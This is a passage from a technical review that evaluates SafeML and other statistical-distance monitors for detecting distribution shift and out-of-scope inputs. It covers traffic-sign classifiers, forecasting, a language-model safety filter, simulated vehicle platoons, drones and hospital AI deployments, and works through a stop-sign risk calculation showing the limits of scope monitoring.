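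The second example is harder to interpret. Fraunhofer IESE used a person detector trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and treated street scenes from Cityscapes as out of scope. SCUE again separated the datasets, with values between 0.01 and 0.15 on COCO and about 0.44 on Cityscapes. But SCUE is supposed to estimate how badly the model performs, and the demonstration doesn't include the detector's actual performance on Cityscapes. If the detector finds people in street scenes about as well as in other photographs, 0.44 is a large overestimate.

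Calibration therefore seems to carry over reasonably well between kinds of image damage, but poorly from a missing class to image damage. Nobody has published the reverse test, which would calibrate SCUE on fog and blur and then use it to estimate errors on a new sign class. That case matters more for scope, because it includes changes that developers didn't anticipate.

### Forecasts, sentences and quantum classifiers

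SafeML's developers have extended the method beyond image classification. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also list applications in robotics and inspecting wind turbine blades. The published measurements for three of the extensions are preliminary, and two of those extensions don't detect a shift in a batch of inputs.

Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, applied the distances to models that forecast a stock's closing price for the next day. StaDRe gives a reliability score based on the model's errors on similar training sequences and the Wasserstein distance to those sequences. StaDRo classifies the model as robust or not robust on a sequence. Developers fit a curve that relates forecasting error to distance, then find the distance at which the error reaches the largest acceptable value. The model counts as robust on any sequence whose distance is below that threshold.

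The published table covers 24 periods of 70 days for Google and JP Morgan, and all 24 verdicts were correct. For Google, a period counted as robust if its root mean square error was below 500. The errors were between 25 and 284 in the first eight periods and between 620 and 1,287 in the last three.

The periods seem to come from the same validation data that Akram and colleagues used to fit the curves, so this is not an independent test. They also excluded stocks whose prices showed no shift. A rising share price can by itself increase both distance and error, because it moves prices away from the training data and makes the same percentage error larger in absolute terms. Within the acceptable range, larger distances did not reliably mean larger errors. For JP Morgan, the error was 7.2 in a period at distance 67 but only 3.3 in a period at distance 79. A monitor of this kind is also less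 necessary for daily forecasts than for traffic signs, because developers can measure the forecast error directly the next day.

SafeLLM (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) is a filter for the output of language models that give maintenance advice for offshore wind turbines. An encoder turns each generated sentence into a vector, and the filter flags the sentence if its vector is close enough to that of any sentence in a dictionary of unsafe ones. Walker and colleagues tested the Wasserstein distance against cosine similarity, the usual measure for such vectors, in ten categories of safety advice.

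Cosine similarity was more accurate in seven of the ten categories and averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for Wasserstein distance. But Wasserstein had the higher average AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.725. These results are hard to reconcile because Wasserstein's best accuracy in one category was only 50%, although its AUROC was at least 0.65 in every category, which should allow a threshold that does better than guessing. The explanation may be that Walker and colleagues changed the thresholds in steps such as 0.005. Steps of that size could be too coarse for Wasserstein distance, for which they use a limit of 0.0042 elsewhere in the paper.

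One reason to expect Wasserstein to do worse here is that it compares the sets of numbers in two vectors and ignores their positions. Two vectors with the same numbers in a different order therefore have distance zero, even if the sentences mean different things. The results are more uncertain because ChatGPT both wrote the test sentences and labelled them "safe" or "unsafe". The evidence for SafeLLM's hallucination check, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, is one example with ten sentences.

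Dunn and colleagues tested quantum classifiers on four small datasets, using a simulated quantum computer, and measured the distance between a model's correct and incorrect outputs. The strongest correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.54, but with four datasets a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. They advise interpreting the result cautiously. The correlation is also positive, so accuracy tended to be higher where the distance was larger. This doesn't contradict SafeML, because the distance is not between training and field data, but it doesn't support SafeML either.

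### Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of batch tests

The most useful evidence on batch comparisons predates SafeML, although Aslansefat and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had found no publications on monitoring the safety and accuracy of classifiers with statistical distances. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of testing whether a batch of images comes from the same distribution as earlier data. Rabanser and colleagues applied ten types of shift to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotation, deliberate attacks and the removal of images of one class. They varied the severity of the shift, the share of affected images and the number of images in the batch. Each test used a 5% significance level, and they repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

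Three kinds of test are most relevant. The first applies the KS test to each feature separately and raises an alarm if any p-value is below 5% divided by the number of features. Dividing the threshold this way, called the Bonferroni correction, prevents a large number of features from causing many false alarms. The second, a kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all features together by checking whether inputs are more similar within each sample than between the two samples. The third trains a new network, called a domain classifier, to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the distributions differ.

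| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features of an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not tested |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The figures are detection rates averaged over all the shifts. KS on softmax outputs was the best method overall, and it is convenient because the classifier already computes these outputs. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones despite the strict correction. Separate tests can miss changes that affect only the dependence between features, but such changes may have been rare among these shifts.

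The column for 100 images is the most relevant to SafeML, whose studies of traffic signs and simulated driving used buffers of 15 to 140 inputs. At that size, even the best method missed about half of the shifts. Detection rates varied widely with the type and strength of the shift. With 100 images, KS on softmax outputs detected 70% of strong rotations, translations and zooms, but only 3% of weak noise. It detected the removal of images of one class 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A sign classifier on a motorway under repair faces a similar but larger change in class proportions.

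Detection also depends on what share of the images in the batch are affected. In batches of 100 images, the same method detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that single-input outlier detection may be better when few inputs are unusual.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the reference data showed objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this difference, but it has no noticeable effect on accuracy. *Failing Loudly* thus confirms in practice that statistical significance is a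 poor guide to whether a shift is harmful. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the wider literature, much of which is not aimed at finding the shifts that change a model's performance.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues used the domain classifier to find the new images that differed most from the old data. People would then label these images, and developers would check the model's accuracy on them. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. The resulting accuracy estimate should be pessimistic, because the selected images are the most unusual. Learning the link between distance and error in advance, as SafeML does, requires no labels during operation, but it depends on the new shift resembling those in the calibration set.

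### Recent tests by other researchers

No published study from outside the SafeML group seems to compare SafeML as a whole with strong alternatives. Other researchers test the distances SafeML uses, often as baselines for their own methods. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses KS on inputs and Wasserstein on predictions as baselines for a method that monitors how a model's explanations change. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares KS and a kernel method with a domain classifier on synthetic data.

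A much larger test comes from the online shop Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the detection rates from *Failing Loudly* to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then made artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the shop's recommendation system. Their tests compared the joint distribution of 11 columns before and after the change, including an outcome column constructed for the experiment.

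A fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the batches with strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Its value had a correlation of 0.94 with the size of the change. A version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over 100 random directions had a correlation of 0.82 and a false alarm rate of about 10%. Pullu and colleagues had fixed its threshold in advance, so a different one might have reduced the false alarms.

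KS applied to each column separately raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not anything had changed. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, and their values differed between the reference and the new data because of how the researchers had sampled them. Under the Bonferroni rule, one such column is enough to cause an alarm every time. SafeML usually averages over features, so the column would instead add at most 1/11, or 0.09, to every average distance. Developers could fix either problem by removing these columns, since the fault lies in the choice of columns and not in KS. Neither MMD nor Wasserstein reliably detected the artificial change when it affected less than 0.6% of the outcomes.

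Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, come closest to comparing batch tests with single-input detectors. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others with the same types of scene. The accuracy of one network, ResNet18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the collection with the larger drop. They applied KS, Cramér-von Mises, Wasserstein, MMD and other tests to the network's features, in batches of 16, 32 and 64 photographs.

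Larger batches generally gave higher detection rates, and Cramér-von Mises did well even with batches of 16 photographs. Six single-input detectors, including the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that batch tests generally detect the shift better but take longer. Their timings exclude the wait for a batch to fill, which could take longer than the computation on a drone.

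The results don't show which kind of monitor is better. Almansour and Tonguz report how often the batch tests flagged shifted batches, but not how often they flagged unshifted ones, so a test that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. They also compare decisions based on 16 or more photographs with decisions based on one. A developer could give a single-input detector the same advantage by averaging its scores over the batch. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.724 for single photographs, which would rise to about 0.99 for an average of 16 if the scores were independent and roughly normally distributed with equal spread.

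Averaging a softmax-based score over each batch would be a strong baseline for SafeML and would need little computation. It would not detect changes that leave the average the same, and it would need its own threshold for whole batches. The SafeML studies on traffic signs did not include this baseline, although their networks already produced the softmax outputs.

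## Evidence from simulated systems and real deployments

Most of the experiments so far end when the monitor raises an alarm. In a car or a hospital, the alarm has to lead to an action, and unnecessary actions have downsides. How much a monitor helps therefore depends on how often its alarms are correct, how early they come and what the system does next.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

Suppose 0.05% of a camera's frames are out of scope, and a monitor flags 90% of those frames and 5% of the rest. In a million frames, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 that are out of scope and raises 49,975 false alarms on the other 999,500. Only 450 of its 50,425 alarms, or about 0.9%, are true.

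At 30 frames a second, this monitor raises about 1.5 false alarms every second. No driver could respond to them all, and a car that braked each time would be useless. Even a 100% detection rate would raise the share of true alarms only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from the conventional 5% to 0.045%.

A system can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames. Suppose it checks one second of video at a time and raises an alarm only if the monitor flags at least 10 of the 30 frames. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the system would raise a false alarm about once in 240 hours of driving. When the car has left its scope, the monitor flags about 27 of the 30 frames, so an alarm is practically certain.

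Buffering delays the alarm. The 120-frame buffer in the CARLA driving study takes four seconds to fill, and a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time. The alarm can also miss brief events. An unfamiliar sign that appears in only five frames would trigger it less than 1% of the time, even though the monitor flags most of those five frames.

Waiting is less effective in practice because successive frames are not independent. In the extreme case where every false alarm lasts for a whole one-second window, 5% of windows contain only flagged frames, and the system raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. For real systems, the average time between false alarms is presumably somewhere between 20 seconds and 240 hours. Developers have to measure it on continuous recordings, because testing on shuffled frames would greatly overestimate it.

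### SafeML in a simulated platoon

Arshadizadeh and colleagues built SafeML into a safety model of a vehicle platoon, in which a human drives the first vehicle and automated vehicles follow closely behind. A classifier reads the speed limit signs, and SafeML marks each picture as familiar or unfamiliar. Both results go into a Bayesian network, together with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor data. The network combines this uncertain evidence into probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control.

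The researchers kept the distances and sensor quality constant and varied the sign, the speed and the SafeML flag. The table shows three of the six states. Without a flag, the probabilities are the same whether SafeML is absent or has accepted the picture.

| Vehicle's speed | SafeML flag | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the limit the classifier read | No | 42.5% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
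| Above the limit the classifier read | No | 10.2% | 31.8% | 4.0% |
| Below the limit the classifier read | Yes | 2.4% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Above the limit the classifier read | Yes | 3.0% | 17.6% | 42.5% |

Arshadizadeh and colleagues list ten cases with SafeML. The strongest support for the design comes from two of them, in which the classifier mistook a 30 km/h sign for a limit of 60 or 80 while the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h. Without SafeML, the most likely state for the speeding vehicle would have been "fully safe". SafeML flagged both pictures, which made "critical ML failure" the most likely state.

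SafeML flagged six other pictures. The classifier had misread four of them, but the vehicle was below the true limit each time, so these errors had not hidden any speeding. The other two were 80 km/h signs that the classifier had read correctly. In one case, the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h, and the false alarm caused a fallback in a normal situation. In the other, it was travelling at 90 km/h. Without the flag, the most likely state would have been "elevated risk" and the vehicle would have slowed down, which was the right response. The false alarm caused the general fallback instead.

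Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe the fallback after a false alarm as non-disruptive. That is plausible if false alarms are occasional, but a platoon that fell back every 20 seconds would lose most of its purpose. Their ten cases can't show how often this would happen, because they are a small selection focused on misclassified pictures. The pictures also came from the same dataset as the training data, so none was clearly out of scope. Since the probabilities depend on how the designers set up the network, the table mainly shows that the network responds to a flag as intended. The study did not measure collisions or braking.

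### What a system can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to decide before deployment what the system will do immediately after an alarm, how they will assess its impact and how they will fix the cause. The immediate options include ignoring the model's output, using a safe default value, widening a safety margin, handing control to a person and stopping.

Aviation has established designs for ignoring an output. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that disconnects a complex function or marks its output as invalid. This protects against wrong outputs if the aircraft can do without the function for a while. Otherwise, a backup has to take over. Developers can then apply the strictest safety standards to a simple monitor or backup and less strict ones to the machine learning model. However, simple checks,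 such as whether an input is within a permitted range, may miss unsafe outputs, and more complex monitors are harder to verify.

SafeML's procedure recommends handing control to a person when the distance is very large. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts often question whether this works in cars whose drivers may take their eyes off the road. Drivers need time to understand the situation, and current perception systems may not detect problems far enough ahead to give them that time. A monitor that has to fill a buffer before it can respond leaves drivers even less time.

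Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, compared default values with wider margins in a simulated platoon. A model estimates the friction coefficient μ between the leading vehicle's tyres and the road, which determines how hard that vehicle can brake. If friction is the only limit, its braking distance from speed v is

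v² / (2gμ),

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the leading vehicle needs 18.5 metres to stop if μ is 1.1 and 25.5 metres if μ is 0.8. A follower that assumes 0.8 can therefore drive 7 metres closer than one that assumes 1.1. But if the true value is 1.1, the leader can stop sooner than the follower expects, and the gap is 7 metres too short. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so the safe default is the highest value the vehicle could plausibly encounter, which Groß and colleagues set at 1.1.

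In the default-value design, the model outputs one friction value and the probability that the true value is higher. If this probability exceeds an accepted limit, the system uses 1.1. In the wider-margin design, the model outputs a probability distribution, and the system uses the lowest friction value for which the probability that the true value is higher stays within the limit. Suppose the estimate for a wet road is 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the accepted limit is 1 in 100,000. The wider-margin design then uses about 0.85, while the default-value design may have to use 1.1.

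The table shows the average safe distance between two vehicles travelling at the same speed. In the rows with a variable limit, the limit is a probability of 1 in 100,000 while a driver is supervising and 1 in a million otherwise.

| How the system handles friction | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always assumes 1.1 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Same uncertainty estimate in every situation | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
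| Default value, fixed limit | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Default value, variable limit | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Wider margin, fixed limit | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Wider margin, variable limit | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design reduced the distance by 4.3 metres with either reaction time. This was a 29% reduction with the short reaction time and 13% with the long one, which adds 18.7 metres to every distance. Nearly half of the reduction came from replacing an all-or-nothing response with a graded one. This is a good argument for monitors such as SCUE, which give a value between 0 and 1.

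The simulation measured road space, though, and assumed that the model's uncertainty estimates were correct, which is not guaranteed when a vehicle is outside its scope. If a scope monitor could only show that the chance of being out of scope was below 1%, that bound would be far above both accepted limits, and the system would still have to use the default value. Even that default is only the highest friction expected within the intended context.

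### SafeML on drones

Search-and-rescue drones can respond to an alarm more easily than a car on a motorway. In *Multi-Partner Project*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the EU project SESAME that uses SafeML to compare a sliding window of camera images with a reference set from the training data. When the uncertainty about detecting people is high, another component estimates how serious it would be to miss someone. The drone scans the area again if it would be very serious, and otherwise continues to its next task. SafeML also affects whether the drone can rely on its camera for navigation. A drone that can no longer navigate well enough can hold its position, return to base or land.

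The project tested the drones in the field and in simulation, and reports 91% availability and 99.8% search accuracy. These figures are for the complete system, which also monitors batteries, rotors, neuron activity and cyberattacks, so they don't measure SafeML's contribution.

Inspecting offshore wind turbine blades is another of SafeML's listed applications. RWE's *Danish Drone Breakthrough* (2026) announced the first autonomous inspection of operating offshore turbines by a camera drone. This is progress in flying and photographing, but it is not evidence that SafeML would notice unfamiliar blade images at sea. No published field trial seems to have tested this.

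### Hospital X-rays during COVID-19

Medicine has more evidence from real changes in data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a batch comparison would have detected the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

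Their monitor described each X-ray by features from an autoencoder together with the classifier's 14 outputs. It used MMD, the kernel test from *Failing Loudly*, to compare 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one. Each period normally lasted 30 days, with 30 days between them. The test detected a change when COVID-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, both times with a delay. The classifier's AUROC stayed roughly the same throughout.

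The result shows that a batch comparison can detect a large natural change that does not appear in the usual performance figures. It does not establish that the monitor would have helped the hospital, because Kore and colleagues ran the test on past data and they say that the changes were obvious to radiologists. The stable AUROC also does not show whether the classifier could recognize COVID-19, since it measures only how well the classifier recognized the 14 findings, whose correct labels a program had extracted from radiologists' reports.

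Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by replacing part of a batch with X-rays from one group of patients. In a batch of 4,000 X-rays, the monitor detected the change when 5% were replaced with X-rays from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Part of the difference comes from how common each group already was. Young patients were only 6% of the original population, so replacing 5% of the batch nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Older patients were already 62%, and replacing 30% raised their share to about 73%.

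With 4,000 X-rays, the monitor detected a change in the share of men when 40% of the batch was replaced with X-rays of men, but with 500 it did not detect even the largest change tested. The dataset contains about 4,000 X-rays per month, so this hospital system would need about a month to fill the larger batch, and a small clinic would need much longer.

Kore and colleagues propose that an alarm should prompt the hospital to label new X-rays and measure the classifier's performance again. This seems reasonable, because a false alarm then creates some labelling work but does not interrupt care. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a more recent study of chest X-ray monitors, cites guidance that hospitals should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. It also discusses which response is justified when different kinds of monitors disagree.

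### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis warning model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The model, from the health records company Epic Systems, warned staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

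Nurses at a Michigan hospital reported too many alerts from a sepsis model, and the hospital paused the model between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Wong and colleagues then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals, including this one. From three weeks before each health system's first case to three weeks after, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

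A simple chart of the share of patients with an alert might have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, that share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. In the three weeks after the week of the first case, it was 10.6%, 15.2% and 20.5%. The total number of alerts, which is what nurses experience, did not rise until the second of these three weeks because the hospitals had fewer patients. However, this pattern is easy to see in hindsight, and data from a single hospital would vary more than the combined data from 24.

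A clear rise in alerts does not show that the model is wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. A monitor of the inputs could have detected that more patients had a fever, but not that the fevers now had a different cause. This change in cause was concept drift, and detecting it required medical judgment or new diagnoses.

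### Monitors in daily hospital use

Another sepsis model, COMPOSER, has a built-in single-input detector. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of predicting their risk. The label also covers data entry errors and missing measurements. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes the model's use in two emergency departments in San Diego. Deployment there was associated with a 17% relative reduction in in-hospital sepsis deaths, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025). This result is encouraging for the whole system, but the predictions and the staff's response to them presumably account for much of it, so it is weak evidence about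 the detector alone.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader monitoring programme at the Mayo Clinic, covering 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff check weekly charts of how often each algorithm runs and use Kolmogorov-Smirnov and other tests to compare image settings and patient data. The system also sends an alert for a new scanner model or a value outside the range seen before.

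Some of the most useful signals were simple. The weekly count for two algorithms dropped to zero because images no longer reached them. In one case, someone had changed the text label of a type of scan, and the team updated the routing rules. In the other, the hospital's technical systems had changed, and the team retired the algorithm because a similar one was available. Before the monitoring programme, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

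A third case was a real scope problem. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. The specialists who correct its outlines reported individual failures, but each one looked different. With the help of statistics, a yearly review of the data found the common cause, which was large images and thin slices. The team set a fixed rule to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model. The specialists' median time per case was 44 minutes without an AI outline and 19 minutes with one, but the failing runs often took over an hour before they stopped, so excluding these images saved time.

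*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Eindhoven that monitors how much staff correct AI outlines of organs and other structures before radiotherapy. In six months, the monitor flagged 93 of 3,093 outlines because the corrections were unusually large or small. Manual review traced 12 of the 93 to human error. The monitor also detected that outlines of the humerus, the upper arm bone, had become worse after a software update, which staff noticed at the same time.

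Corrections act as new labels, so this monitor can detect errors even when the inputs look normal. However, it depends on people checking every outline, and it does not test whether a patient is within the model's scope. Van Acht and colleagues say they could not prevent staff from applying the models outside their intended use, but did not consider this a problem because several people check the results.

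### Missing field evidence

The most important missing evidence is a comparison of accidents, patient outcomes or at least wrong decisions in the same system with and without its input monitor. The Mayo Clinic report describes only problems that the team found, so we cannot tell how many it missed. Van Acht and colleagues did not test their monitor's sensitivity or false alarm rate. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), a simulation with past retinal images, recommends that before using such monitors live, researchers test them on shifts that a deployed AI system has actually encountered.

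There are no field reports of SafeML on public roads comparable to those from hospitals. The evidence comes from image datasets and simulations, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues list tests on real hardware as future work. Car makers and factories may have tested similar monitors, but outsiders can't judge the method from unpublished results.

Many hospitals also lack a system like the Mayo Clinic's. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, based on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. Informal feedback worked in Michigan because nurses saw every alert. It would work less well for an AI system that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists should still read a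 random sample of the X-rays the system calls normal. If 1% of the system's normal reports were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error 95% of the time, even if the inputs looked no different from the training data.

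## Why these methods cover only uncertainty about scope

A monitor that only detects unfamiliar inputs is not designed to find errors on familiar ones. How much this matters depends on how often the model fails inside its scope and how often it is used outside it. Kläs and colleagues add up both risks for a car that must stop at stop signs.

### The stop sign calculation

The dangerous failure in their example is a stop sign that the classifier misses without warning that its answer may be wrong. The target is that this happens at fewer than 0.2% of stop signs, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that they meet it. (Kläs and colleagues chose these and the following figures for illustration.)

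If the car never leaves its scope, public roads in Germany, ordinary testing is enough. In a representative test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the classifier may miss at most 148. A miss rate of 0.2% would mean 200 misses, but the required confidence lowers the limit.

Now let p be the probability that the classifier misses a stop sign inside its scope, and q the probability that the car is outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues assume that the classifier always fails there, so the total probability of failure is at most

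p(1 − q) + q.

Experts estimate q from where the fleet has driven and how often the authorities have changed signs. If q is 0.0005, p can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Being out of scope at one stop sign in 2,000 therefore uses up a quarter of the permitted risk. This counts every out-of-scope case as a failure, which is probably too pessimistic, but developers have no representative data to justify a lower failure rate.

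Warnings can recover some of this. Let d be the share of in-scope failures that a runtime check detects, and g the share of out-of-scope inputs that a scope check detects. An in-scope failure goes unnoticed if the car is in scope, the classifier fails and the runtime check misses the failure. An out-of-scope failure goes unnoticed if the scope check misses it. The total is

p(1 − q)(1 − d) + q(1 − g).

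Kläs and colleagues use p(1 − q − d) + q(1 − g) instead. This omits the term pqd, because (1 − q)(1 − d) multiplies out to 1 − q − d + qd. Their total is therefore too low, here by less than 4 in 10 million, which makes no practical difference. Developers with a larger q should use the exact formula.

In the example, the runtime check detects 85 of about 200 in-scope failures, or 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the developers can claim only about 30%. The scope check compares the car's GPS position with the German border. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and the check detects 99% of that half, g is 49.5%.

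| What the developers take into account | Highest allowed p | Misses allowed in 100,000 test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only, with q = 0 | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Out-of-scope use, with q = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| Also detection of in-scope failures, with d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | about 160 |
| Also the location check, with g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | about 190 |

Kläs and colleagues also consider wrong labels in the test data. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label hides a real failure, the highest allowed p falls by 0.001 in every row. In the first row, the classifier may miss at most 63 signs instead of 148. Assuming that every wrong label hides a failure is pessimistic, but in this example wrong labels use up twice as much of the permitted risk as out-of-scope use does. The developers might gain more from checking their labels than from improving the scope monitor.

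### Why SafeML stays out of the sum

Kläs and colleagues clearly recommend out-of-scope detectors such as SafeML but consider it "questionable" to include them in the calculation, because developers have no representative out-of-scope inputs for estimating g.

The location check is different because it detects one known kind of out-of-scope use. Developers can estimate how often cars go abroad and how reliably GPS shows this, without claiming anything about other out-of-scope use. The estimate still involves judgment, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. If 30% of out-of-scope use happened abroad instead of 50%, the highest allowed p would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0024.

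A batch monitor has a further problem, because g counts individual stop signs that come with a warning. Suppose a car passes 600 signs outside its scope, and SafeML raises an alarm after the first 120. Those 120 signs came without a warning, so g is about 80% for this trip. For a trip with fewer than 120 signs, g is zero.

A monitor that does not count is still worth using, because q may be wrong. Suppose the experts overlooked a cause of out-of-scope use that is as common as all the others together. The true q is then 0.001, and a system that just met the target in the last row of the table has a failure probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.002. If SafeML detected half of the overlooked cases in time, the probability would fall to 0.00225, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will detect half, or any other share.

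Kläs and colleagues call such detectors a last line of defence against problems that nobody considered. In the second branch of their safety argument, developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not they meet the numerical target. SafeML would fit in this branch. Farhad and colleagues similarly describe methods like theirs as building blocks for a wider safety concept.

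### What a perfect scope monitor would miss

If a scope monitor detects every out-of-scope input and never raises a false alarm, g is 1. Without a check for in-scope failures, the remaining risk is then p(1 − q). If p is 1% and q is 0.05%, the monitor reduces the total risk from 1.05% to 1.00%, which is still five times the target.

Part of p comes from the model itself. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, distinguish three reasons why a trained model differs from the ideal one:

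- The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the correct function, like the linear classifier on the XOR pattern.
- The training data are only a sample, so the model that fits them best may not be the best one for all signs.
- The training procedure may stop at a model that does not even fit the training data as well as possible.

A model can make all of these errors on pictures from exactly the distribution it was trained on. Any statistical distance between those pictures and the training data is due to chance alone.

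Poor inputs can cause many more errors. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier on series of pictures taken as a car approaches a German traffic sign. They added rain, darkness, haze, glare, dirt, a steamed-up lens and motion blur, in realistic combinations based on weather records and a street map. They defined the scope as driving in Germany in all these conditions, so every picture was in scope.

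The classifier misread 7.89% of the pictures, and a perfect scope monitor would not have raised an alarm on any of these errors. A simple method unrelated to scope, taking a majority vote over the pictures seen so far, reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth picture.

Scope monitors ought to detect concept drift but often can't. Kläs counts concept drift as a failure of scope compliance, because the model was built for a relationship between inputs and correct outputs that no longer holds. Input monitors miss drift that leaves the input distribution p(x) unchanged, so they do not cover even all of scope uncertainty.

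Kläs considers drift unavoidable in the long run for most applications, since test data can only come from the past. The stop sign example accounts for this by letting q grow over time, so the safety argument holds only for a limited period. If p is 0.0012 and the system has no runtime checks, the target allows a q of up to about 0.0008. If q starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0001 a month, the developers have three months to update the model or collect new evidence.

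### Objections to separating scope from other errors

Many detector scores also rise on in-scope errors, so developers can use them for more than uncertainty about scope, but each use needs its own evidence. For example, a blurred sign often lowers the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a score for detecting both in-scope errors and out-of-scope inputs. When developers use a score to detect in-scope errors, it contributes to d, which they can measure on labelled in-scope failures. When they use it to detect out-of-scope inputs, it contributes to g, which they can't infer from a high d.

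Not every score works well for both tasks, either. A detector that uses the energy score, for example, would accept the blurred sign that could be a 30 or an 80. Batch comparisons are even less suitable for finding individual errors.

SCUE might seem to cover model fit and input quality as well as scope, because its developers fit it to the classifier's error rate.

SCUE doesn't cover errors on familiar inputs. A batch of clean pictures whose distance from the training data is small enough gets an uncertainty of 0, even if the model misclassifies some of them. SCUE reflects errors only to the extent that the inputs, or the features computed from them, also change.

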